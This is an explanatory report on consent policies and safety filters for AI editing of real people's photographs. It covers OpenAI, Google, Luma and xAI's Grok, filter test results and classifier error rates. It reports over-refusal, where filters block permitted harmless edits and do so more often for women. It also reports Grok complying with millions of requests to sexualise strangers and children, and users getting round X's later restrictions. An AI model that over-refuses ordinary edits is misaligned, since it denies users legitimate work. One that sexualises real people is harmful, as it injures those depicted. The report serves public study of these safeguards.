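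OpenAI's phrase "confuse authenticity" is unclear about ordinary edits. Anyone who saw a realistic photograph of a friend, edited to show a different jacket, would take it for a real picture, but the change may matter to nobody. OpenAI doesn't explain whether an edit has to mislead people about something important, or whether it is enough that viewers wouldn't notice the change.

Google states its consent rule in three ways. Its prohibited-use policy bans, for example, using personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent", so whether consent is needed depends on local law. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement with almost the same title, goes further, counting "using someone's image without their consent" as a violation of privacy. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* reminds developers to have "the necessary rights to any images you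 upload".

A user can have the rights to an image without the consent of the person in it. For example, copyright in a wedding portrait usually belongs to the photographer, who can license the picture to a newspaper, an advertiser or a user who has never spoken to the bride.

Luma AI, which offers image and video generation, has a stricter consent rule for sexual images. Its *Content Policy* bans showing a real person in a sexualised context without "explicit, freely given, and documented consent". Documentation is the most important condition, because it means the user must have evidence to show if a dispute arises. OpenAI asked for explicit consent in 2025 but didn't tell users to keep a record of it.

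### OpenAI's case against blanket refusals

Before March 2025, ChatGPT refused requests for pictures of public figures, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*. OpenAI dropped that rule when it released image generation in GPT-4o. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to more precise rules meant to prevent real-world harm.

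Jang wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, because after every launch they discover good uses that they hadn't imagined. Staff at OpenAI would ask whether anyone needs better memes when people could use the same memes to offend. Jang rejected the question because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. Jang also argued that the losses from refusing are easy to overlook, because nobody can point to the pictures, jokes and ideas that a ban prevented.

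Jang added that a refusal can itself be insulting. The earlier model had refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look moreAsian" and "make this person heavier", which implied that there was something offensive about looking Asian or being heavy. Jang said better technical controls allowed OpenAI to replace such refusals with narrower ones. OpenAI still chose the stricter option whenever a decision involved people under 18.

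The developer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the change, writing that when OpenAI was the only laboratory with models worth using, its restrictions felt like San Francisco's cultural values "being pushed on the entire world". The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that OpenAI may also have been responding to competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 put almost no restrictions on images, and to political pressure on American companies to moderate less. Such motives could explain the timing of the change, but they don't show that the argument for it is wrong.

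The argument for trusting the user's creativity works best when the user is the person in the picture. Someone who wants to see their own face twenty kilos heavier risks only their own feelings. When the picture shows somebody else, that person may be humiliated, so trusting the user's creativity doesn't settle the question. A bully might use the same words as a harmless user, "Make this person heavier", with a photograph of a classmate. OpenAI's current policies address that case by its purpose, with a ban on "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors".

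OpenAI didn't want to judge who was "important enough" for special protection, so Jang's team created an opt-out list for public figures. According to the July 2025 page, ChatGPT can often draw a public figure from a written request. The page links to a form for those who don't want to be drawn.

Critics object that this puts the work on the people who could be depicted rather than on those who want to make fakes. A mayor or a minor actor has to learn that the form exists, find out that the model can draw them and ask OpenAI to stop, and would have to do the same at every other company with such a list. Jang described the list as open to "anyone who can be depicted by our models", but the form is for public figures. A reader asked under Jang's post what "normal" people were supposed to do.

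On paper, OpenAI's 2025 rules protected private people more than public figures. ChatGPT can't draw an unknown dentist from a name, so a user has to upload a photograph, which required the dentist's explicit consent. Uploading a photograph of a senator also required consent, but a user could get a picture without it by typing the senator's name. In the Digital Camera World test, by contrast, Gemini refused Trump's name but accepted his photograph.

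The best argument for an opt-out, rather than requiring permission first, is that it allows political satire. Few politicians would agree to a picture mocking them. But they can still block such pictures by opting out. OpenAI described its opt-out form as stopping all depictions of a person, so a senator who used it to prevent convincing fakes would also block cartoons.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for its Sora app, which it closed in April 2026. The app blocked depictions of public figures unless they had enrolled their own likeness, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI's general policies now mention neither public figures nor an opt-out list. They apply the same test to everyone's likeness, based on whether the person consented and whether the use could confuse people.

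Google gives people a remedy only after someone has made the picture. People can complain to Google if a Gemini app user has generated or altered their likeness without explicit consent. The person complaining must be at least 18, sign in to a personal Google account, give their full legal name, pass a selfie check and upload a copy of the picture. They can't submit the form if Google's software classifies the picture as not made by Google's AI. If the complaint succeeds, the user who made the picture may lose their account, but Google handles requests to remove the picture separately.

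This requires even more of the person depicted than OpenAI's form does. Victims often don't know that a fake exists, and those who do may not have a copy. A 15-year-old whose classmate's older brother used Gemini to make a fake of them can't file this complaint.

### Six requests under each rule

The table applies each rule separately to six requests. "Consent for every edit" is OpenAI's July 2025 wording, and "consent if confusing" is its November 2026 wording. The user asking for a headshot is an adult who isn't famous.

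| Request | No photographs of people | No children or public figures | No sexual or revealing edits | Consent for every edit | Consent if confusing | Opt-out for public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a grandparent's portrait | Blocks | Permits | Permits | Blocks if the grandparent is dead | Permits | Permits |
| Remove a child's braces | Blocks | Blocks | Permits | Blocks without consent | Unclear without consent | Permits |
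| Change a friend's outfit | Blocks | Permits | Permits unless revealing | Blocks without consent | Unclear without consent | Permits |
| Put a politician in a satirical scene | Blocks | Blocks | Permits unless sexual | Blocks without consent | Permits an obvious joke | Permits until the politician opts out |
| Turn the user's selfie into a headshot | Blocks | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
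| Undress a classmate | Blocks | Blocks if under 18 | Blocks | Blocks without consent | Permits an obvious fake | Permits |

Only the ban on sexual and revealing edits blocks the undressing request while allowing the other five. These six requests make the rule look better than it is, because the only plainly harmful one is sexual. The rule would also allow an edit that puts the father in handcuffs, or a realistic fake news photograph of the politician taking a bribe.

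OpenAI's newer wording has the opposite gap. It would cover the convincing picture of the bribe, but not a nude of a classmate with "fake" printed across it, because that picture would confuse nobody. OpenAI needs its separate ban on non-consensual intimate content to cover the nude. Whether to allow the edits involving the braces and the friend's outfit remains a matter of judgement.

The rules also differ in what someone has to know to apply them. A picture shows whether it contains a face or a naked body, but not who is asking for the edit. A parent and a stranger who both want to remove a child's braces from a photo would upload the same file.

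## How filters decide which edits to block

A filter on a hosted model uses the uploaded file, the typed instruction and whatever the provider knows about the account to estimate whether the person pictured is real, how old they are and what the edit would do to them. OpenAI outlines its filters and reports some test results in the system cards it publishes with its image models. Outside researchers have tested several companies' editors by sending them thousands of requests.

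### Four checks on one request

Suppose a man uploads a photo of a colleague in a T-shirt and shorts beside a swimming pool and asks ChatGPT to change her clothes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes four checks on a request like this.

A language model checks each request against OpenAI's policies before the image generator receives anything. This check can block an explicit request for a nude. But it relies mainly on wording, which can be ambiguous, so a request to "change her clothes" could come from someone planning a wedding outfit.

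The upload check looks for photographs that OpenAI won't process, whatever the user's instruction. When it launched image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI compared every upload with known child sexual abuse material, using a tool made by Thorn. If an upload matched, OpenAI rejected it, banned the account and reported the match to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. OpenAI also used a separate classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued. The poolside photograph would pass, and so would most photographs that people upload for nudification, because the person in them is still dressed.

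The joint check considers the photograph and the instruction together, because "remove the clothes" may be a request to tidy a bedroom floor or to undress a colleague. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, doesn't list this as a separate step, although one safety model in that system already received both text and images. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) had already described filters for its video generator that examined uploads, instructions and results together to detect forbidden combinations.

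The output check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. For this check, OpenAI uses a model trained to reason about its content policies. The model can catch an edit that turned out more revealing than the instruction suggested. If the picture passes, the user receives it with a hidden watermark.

None of these checks can establish whether the colleague agreed or detect an insult that depends on private knowledge. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users might harass someone with pictures that only the victim would recognise as harassment.

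Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the system blocks the request. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For Sora, OpenAI set stricter thresholds for uploaded images than for written prompts.

Adding another check also blocks more requests that should be allowed. OpenAI measured this for GPT-4o using thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden pictures. With only the automatic blocking of prompts and outputs, the system produced unsafe pictures in 4.5% of cases and refused 5.9% of the requests that its policies allowed. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests, unsafe pictures fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect everyday use, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The testers had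 deliberately made requests near the limits of what the policies allowed, where a filter is most likely to err, and the everyday test used only written prompts, so neither result gives the error rate for edits of ordinary family photographs.

A small company that builds its own editor may have much weaker checks. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model and lists what it can detect in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The model covers sexual content, violence and self-harm in images, but it covers harassment, hate and sexual content involving minors only in text. A developer who relied on it alone could detect a naked body in a picture but would get no warning that the body was a child's. The document's accuracy figures are also for text only.

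### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 broke OpenAI's policies. The researchers then worked out which of those the filters would have blocked.

The checks on images caught 598 of the 685 harmful images (87.3%), and the checks on prompts caught 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658, so their combined recall, the share of harmful requests or images that a filter catches, was 96.1%. The remaining 27 images would have reached the user.

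The two layers tended to miss the same images. The prompt layer caught 77.2% of all 685 violating images, but only 60 (69%) of the 87 that the image layer missed. The remaining 27 got past both layers, compared with about 20 if the layers' mistakes had been unrelated. A provider therefore can't calculate a layered filter's overall miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of its layers.

OpenAI ran the same prompts, some of them more than once, in a "thinking" mode, where the model reasons about a request before drawing.

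| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policies | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Recall, the share of forbidden pictures that the filters caught, was clearly worse in thinking mode, but users would have seen forbidden pictures at about the same rate. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so the filters had fewer bad images to catch. The ones that remained were probably harder to recognise.

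For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported different measures. It tested two versions, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of the prompts, Flare for 1.41% and Images 2.0 for 1.64%. OpenAI compared the models with a McNemar test, which considers only the prompts where two models had different outcomes. None of the differences in these rates was statistically significant, so chance could explain the apparent improvement.

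The results for sexual prompts are weak evidence of improvement, even though the rate of unsafe images fell fourfold, from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 1.04% for Flare and 0.52% for Sunburst. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts with four, two and one unsafe images respectively, so the whole drop would be a difference of three images.

The two system cards can't be used to track progress from April to September. The 96.1% in the April card is a share of the violating images, whereas the 1.09% in the September card is a share of all the prompts. The April figure closest to the September measure is 27 missed images out of 3,112, or 0.87%. Images 2.0 scored 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September, so the prompts, the grading or the filters must have changed between the tests. The gap between 0.87% and the newer model's 1.09% therefore doesn't show that the newer model is less safe. Only the September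 card compares the models under the same conditions, and it shows no clear difference between them.

Two omissions matter more for photographs of real people. OpenAI gives no separate result for "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", which it groups under "other" with religious satire and attempts to get round the safeguards. It also doesn't report how often its filters refuse permitted requests, although it did for GPT-4o. That rate matters because a filter that blocked every request would have had perfect recall in the April test. OpenAI has since replaced the model with Images 2.6, which has its own system card.

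People who deliberately try to get around such filters sometimes succeed, and a test on a fixed set of prompts can't measure how often a determined person would.

### Filters respond more to words than to pictures

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the uploaded picture affects the decision to block an edit. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, has 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, spread evenly over 11 categories such as violence, hate, sexual content and politics. They paired every image with the same nine instructions, for 5,940 combinations, so any difference in how a system treated safe and unsafe images had to come from the images.

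Three of the instructions were neutral, such as cropping or adjusting the brightness. Another three were meant to reduce a risk, for example by blurring private details. The last three were openly harmful, such as a request to add unsafe elements, and the published paper describes them without giving their exact wording.

The researchers sent all the combinations to four systems. Two were hosted editors, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. The other two both ran Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, one through Alibaba's hosted service and the other on the researchers' own hardware. The researchers calculated three block rates for each system.

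| System | Harmful instructions blocked | Neutral edits to unsafe images blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen, hosted | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, run locally | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Harmless requests" here means neutral edits to safe images and risk-reducing edits to any image. The Qwen model carried out every instruction when run on its own, so the few blocks in the other Qwen result came from Alibaba's service.

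When an instruction was openly harmful, the models were about as likely to carry it out on a safe image as on an unsafe one. Gemini carried out 13.1% of such instructions on safe images and 12.7% on unsafe ones, and GPT carried out 18.5% and 18.3%. The exact wording had a large effect. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time but carried out another for a third of the images, even though OpenAI's moderation model had given both the same risk score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words triggered the refusals.

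Both systems also blocked about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe image less harmful (20.2% for Gemini and 20.5% for GPT). Someone who wants to blur a victim's face before passing a picture to a teacher or the police could be refused because the filter correctly detects an unsafe picture but doesn't account for the purpose of the edit.

The models were generally poor at distinguishing unsafe images from safe ones, but they did better with sexual images. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe images in the sexual category but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%. In the hateful category, GPT allowed edits to safe and unsafe images at nearly the same rate. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' many years of work on nudity detection. This is encouraging for the restrictions that matter most here, but the unsafe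 uploads in this test were already sexual. A nudification request usually starts with an innocent photograph, so the system has to recognise the harm in the instruction or the result.

The low block rate for neutral edits to unsafe images is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues count a refusal as a success, but accept that this is debatable because brightening a violent picture may do no new harm. Their political category includes politicians, ballot boxes and protests, so a press photograph of a march could count as unsafe, and refusing to crop it would be unreasonable. They also selected the images that scored highest on OpenAI's moderation model, which doesn't score pictures for hate or harassment. The results for the sexual and violent categories therefore seem more trustworthy than those for the hateful and political ones.

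The benchmark is also limited as evidence about restrictions on real people. Not all of its images are photographs of people, and half are AI-generated. The Google and OpenAI models date from 2025, and both companies have since released newer ones. The researchers used the developer services, so their results don't include refusals by the chat model in ChatGPT. They also recorded only whether a system returned a picture, which may be harmless even if the instruction was harmful.

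Yang and colleagues also tested 200 ordinary photographs from another collection. Gemini blocked 3.6% of the harmless requests and GPT blocked 0.7%, compared with 14.0% and 11.5% in the main test. The safe images in the main test resembled dangerous ones, as a photograph of a stage fight might. So the systems do react to what a picture shows, and they wrongly block harmless pictures more often when those pictures resemble dangerous ones.

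### Real or synthetic, child or adult, public or private

#### Real or synthetic faces

To enforce a rule about real people, a filter has to judge whether the person in a picture exists, which software can't do reliably. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-4o had the easier task of sorting uploads by whether they showed a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or no photorealistic person. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it found 99% of the photorealistic people, and it was right about 90.5% of the pictures it flagged.

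A convincing AI-made portrait of someone who doesn't exist is photorealistic too, so a classifier like this would treat it as a real person. Yang and colleagues found that the rates at which Gemini and GPT allowed edits differed by less than two percentage points between AI-generated images and those made by people. Erring in this direction is sensible, because a filter that relaxed whenever a face looked artificial could leave a real person unprotected if a phone had smoothed their skin.

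Filters make mistakes even when distinguishing photographs from drawings. OpenAI built a classifier for Sora to reject realistic pictures of children and accept cartoons and sketches of them. It wrongly classified 323 of 1,050 pictures of fictitious children (31%) as real.

#### Children and adults

When GPT-4o's image generator launched, OpenAI didn't allow edits to photorealistic pictures of children, so a mistake about age could block edits to an adult's photograph. OpenAI had tuned the GPT-4o classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, and warned that it might misclassify younger-looking adults. In the test, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the adults. Its precision for children was 80%, so one in five of the pictures it labelled as showing a child was mislabelled.

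The classifier also labelled any picture with both an adult and a child as a picture of a child. A user therefore would not have been able to repair a portrait of three generations if it included even one toddler.

The earlier Sora classifier did better on adults. It missed 34 of 1,589 real children (2.1%) and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 real adults (2.6%). OpenAI used different test images for the two classifiers, so these results don't show that its technology got worse.

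Independent tests show that some error in age estimation is unavoidable. NIST, the American standards institute, reported in 2014 that detecting 98% of people under 21 would mean wrongly flagging 39% of those over 21. According to NIST, the most accurate program at the time was off by 4.3 years on average. Programs have since improved, and in February 2026 the lowest average error for women was 2.9 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. An error of that size still makes it hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

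Shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification because age is hard to judge by appearance. NIST tests age-estimation software on the same principle, and in its May 2026 results the best program wrongly passed 1.7% of minors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. An image editor could use the same threshold, but it can't ask the person in the photograph for identification, so it would have to either refuse many pictures of students and young parents or allow them unchecked.

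Errors also vary with sex and origin. The best program in the February results had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, compared with 2.9 for women overall. In May the company Innovatrics reduced its program's average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. Region of origin is only a rough stand-in for skin colour, and these results come from age-checking programs, not OpenAI's filters.

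OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that age prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups. If its own classifier did so, it would more often block adults in those groups from editing pictures of themselves. The GPT-4o addendum reports the skin tones of the people that the model generates, but it doesn't break down the classifier's errors by skin colour, so there is no published measurement of this plausible bias in the product.

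#### Public figures and private people

A filter can recognise a politician's name in an instruction by comparing it with a list. To recognise the politician's face in a photograph with no name attached, it needs either a model that has learned what famous people look like or a collection of reference faces. Neither normally covers private people, so in practice the filter treats anyone it can't match as private, including a senator if bad light prevents a match.

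People also find it hard to say who counts as a public figure. A town councillor is a public figure only to local voters, and one video can make a teacher famous overnight. A provider could remove some of the technical uncertainty by collecting reference photographs of everybody, but doing so would reduce people's privacy.

For GPT-4o, OpenAI largely avoided the need to recognise public figures by applying the same safeguards to adult public figures as to people in uploaded photographs. It still had to recognise public figures to honour opt-outs and to block photorealistic pictures of those who were minors. The system cards for GPT-4o, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give no error rate for this recognition.

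### Detecting nudity

Nudity is easier to detect than identity because the evidence is in the picture. In a test of about 200 forbidden requests for nude or suggestive videos, Sora's filters caught 97.25% at the input stage and 97.59% once OpenAI also checked the output. About five got through. OpenAI calls these figures "accuracy", but it calculated them only from forbidden requests, so they measure recall and don't show how many harmless beach scenes the filters blocked.

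Other researchers have found that nudity classifiers make this kind of mistake more often with women. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports a test of three classifiers on paintings, where every "unsafe" label counted as a false alarm. Two of them wrongly flagged paintings of women significantly more often than paintings of men. False alarms were most common for art made before the twentieth century.

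The gap may be a different size for holiday photographs than for paintings of Venus, but there is similar evidence from other images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, cites earlier work showing that detectors tend to flag more pictures of women than of men as sexually suggestive. Its researchers still used such a detector to measure how much skin appeared in the generated images, and warned readers about the bias.

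An editing filter with this bias would be more likely to refuse a woman who wants to remove a stranger from her own beach photograph than a man with the same request. Lowering the blocking threshold to protect women from nudification could make that worse. Missed abuse and false alarms both affect women, so a provider that wants to know whether its filter serves them has to measure both errors separately for women and men.

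Published error rates are especially scarce for classifiers that detect child sexual abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial products that detect previously unknown material. It argues that their makers have little incentive to publish thorough evaluations, because they have few competitors and the images needed for testing are illegal to possess. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its classifier on 16 November, with sections on performance across demographic groups and precision in live use.

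### Why most blocked edits can be harmless

When abusive requests are rare, most of the edits a filter blocks can be harmless, even if it catches nearly all abuse. This is because even a small error rate across a huge number of harmless requests can produce more false alarms than correct blocks.

If users request 1,000,000 edits and 0.5% are abusive, a hypothetical filter would face 5,000 abusive edits and 995,000 harmless ones. Assume it blocks 96% of the abusive edits, close to OpenAI's result for Images 2.0, and 3.6% of the harmless ones, the rate Yang and colleagues measured for Gemini on ordinary photographs. It would then stop 4,800 abusive edits and miss 200, but it would also block 35,820 harmless edits. About 12% of its 40,620 blocks would be correct.

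The general formula is

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of edits that are abusive, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless edits that the filter blocks. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Abusive share (p) | Recall (r) | False-alarm rate (f) | Abusive edits stopped | Harmless edits blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
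| 0.5% | 96% | 3.6% | 4,800 | 35,820 | 12% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 3.6% | 5,000 | 35,820 | 12% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 0.5% | 4,800 | 4,975 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 96% | 3.6% | 480 | 35,982 | 1% |

Catching every abusive edit would stop another 200 but would barely change the share of blocks that are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that share to about 49%. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of edits are abusive. If it were ten times lower than assumed here, only about one block in 76 would be correct.

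The age classifier's precision also depends on how common children are in the pictures it checks. OpenAI measured 80% precision on a set in which more than a quarter of the pictures showed photorealistic children. If children appear in a smaller share of real uploads, more than one in five of the classifier's "child" labels will be wrong.

A filter can have low precision without being too strict. In the first row of the table, the filter blocks between seven and eight harmless edits for each abusive one it stops. Many people would accept that ratio if the harmless edits were brighter sunsets and the abusive ones were nudes of classmates, though a refusal does more harm when it affects someone's only photograph of a parent. A provider can also run a slower, more careful second check on blocked requests. In the example, this check would cover only about 4% of all edits, and every false alarm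 it reversed would help a user without letting more abuse through.

Small differences in these rates matter because image models are used at such a large scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the company's output at 4 billion images a week. Only some of these are edits of real people's photographs, but if even 1% were, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would block about 1.4 million harmless edits a week, compared with about 200,000 at 0.5%.

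## Whether restrictions reduce abuse

A refusal prevents abuse only if the user doesn't then make the same picture with another tool. The closest thing to a test of this came from xAI, which gave users of the social network X an image editor with few limits in December 2025. It restricted the editor in January 2026, after people had used it to sexualise a very large number of photographs of strangers.

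### The Grok episode

xAI had built its chatbot Grok into X a year earlier. Users can mention Grok's account in a reply to anyone's post, and the answer appears in the same public thread, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). Once xAI added image editing, a user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a short instruction, and Grok's account would post the altered picture underneath.

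Requests for Grok to undress people increased during December. On the 31st, Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and use of the editor rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

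Maddie, a 23-year-old student, was one of the people affected. She had posted a photograph of herself and her boyfriend in a bar, and on New Year's Day she found that a stranger had used Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini. A second stranger had then replaced the bikini with something smaller. She and her friends reported the pictures to X and never got a response, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article.

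Several groups tried to count the sexual images, using different samples and definitions. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests without filtering for any particular content. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced over 11 days. With the help of AI, CCDH classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

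| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% of images, about 3 million in total |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images, or 1.8 million over nine days |
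| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

The figure of 6,700 is an hourly rate from January, though some later reports treat it as a daily total and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates it to late December. According to the Bloomberg article, Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, analysed one day that month and found about 6,700 such images every hour, or roughly 160,000 over the day. An hourly rate also fits the other counts, since 1.8 million images over nine days is about 8,300 an hour.

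Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports a much lower estimate from the AI detection company Copyleaks, of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. The estimate covered only the stream of images Copyleaks had observed on the day the surge began.

None of the large counts shows how many of the people pictured had consented. CCDH's definition would include a swimsuit image that a woman had requested of herself. But 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in AI Forensics' sample were replies to somebody else, so images people requested of themselves probably make up little of the total.

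The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any errors the software made in judging ages would add to the uncertainty. Separately, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the foundation's analysts found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok's image tool, after users of a dark-web forum boasted about making it.

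### What changed after the restrictions

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this block applied worldwide, but that X blocked generating such pictures from scratch only where they were illegal.

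Conger and colleagues report that the paywall greatly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics reports in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire by 13 and 14 January, down from about half two weeks earlier. Because the total had also fallen since its peak, the number of such images probably fell even more steeply than their share.

It's harder to tell which restriction was responsible. Before the paywall, verified users made 22% of Grok's images, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall would have cut the total by 78%. But it would not have changed the mix of images unless subscribers requested different kinds of images from everyone else. The change in the mix suggests that X had started filtering requests by the time it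 announced the clothing block.

Other events in the same fortnight may also have contributed to the fall on X. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, victims and politicians were protesting, and a craze that Musk had helped to start may have been fading anyway. Nobody can properly separate these effects from that of the restrictions, because there was no comparable network where the editor stayed unrestricted. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis after the restrictions began, which a fading craze wouldn't explain. The restrictions very likely caused a substantial part of the fall.

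The same tests showed that Grok would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the block didn't cover Grok's own website and app. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that users without a subscription could still undress people in photographs. An employee of CIR, a group that investigates online abuse, edited a childhood photograph of themselves to add a bikini without providing identification. CIR's *Grok’d* also reports that on 9 January its analysts found in 15 minutes two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material.

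The pictures on Grok's website were also more explicit. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from the website and app and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. A user who was refused on X could therefore get a more extreme result from the same company's website or app, although it would no longer appear automatically under the victim's post.

#### A count from February and March

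Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still produced sexual images of real people after both restrictions were in place. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they used ten research accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times each day and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

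An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. A researcher then read every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations analysed. The rate is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the photograph.

AI Forensics' figure of 53% is based on what people in the pictures were wearing, while Fontana and colleagues' figure of 3% counts only pictures that someone had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise. A holiday photograph with a new background could be in the first count but not the second, so the two figures don't show that abuse fell. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether it rose or fell, because they have no comparable sample from before the restrictions.

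They may also have missed some of the worst cases, since X or the users could have deleted them before the analysis. Even if all 1,436 missing conversations were abusive, the rate would still be only 5.8%. Their data therefore show that such images were a small minority of Grok's public output by then. But the problem persisted, with confirmed cases throughout the five weeks and a peak of just over 6% on one day.

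Users had made the person's clothes more revealing in 60.4% of the cases and put the person in a sexualised outfit in 54.1%. Only 5.2% involved a change into swimwear, the example X had used in its announcement. This pattern is what one would expect if X had blocked the best-known request and left similar ones open, but the researchers did not report refused requests by type, so they can't show that the bikini filter caused it. Three quarters of the cases combined at least two kinds of change, many of which would look harmless on their own.

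IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit AI-made content that was still on the platform in June. Continued hosting is a failure, but it doesn't show how well the editor's filter worked, because the platform could still host old pictures even if the editor had stopped producing new ones.

X's own records would be better evidence than any of these samples. Fontana and colleagues applied for access to X's data in late 2025, under a European law that lets researchers request it, and X declined. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok and opened a formal investigation. Vergnolle (2026) still treated that investigation as undecided on 3 December 2026, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened an investigation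 on 12 January and published an update in October.

Vergnolle also points out that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The episode therefore shows what happened when a company with very weak safeguards added some. It is weaker evidence of how much abuse a company like OpenAI would prevent by making already strict filters a little stricter.

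### Tools that have no such limits

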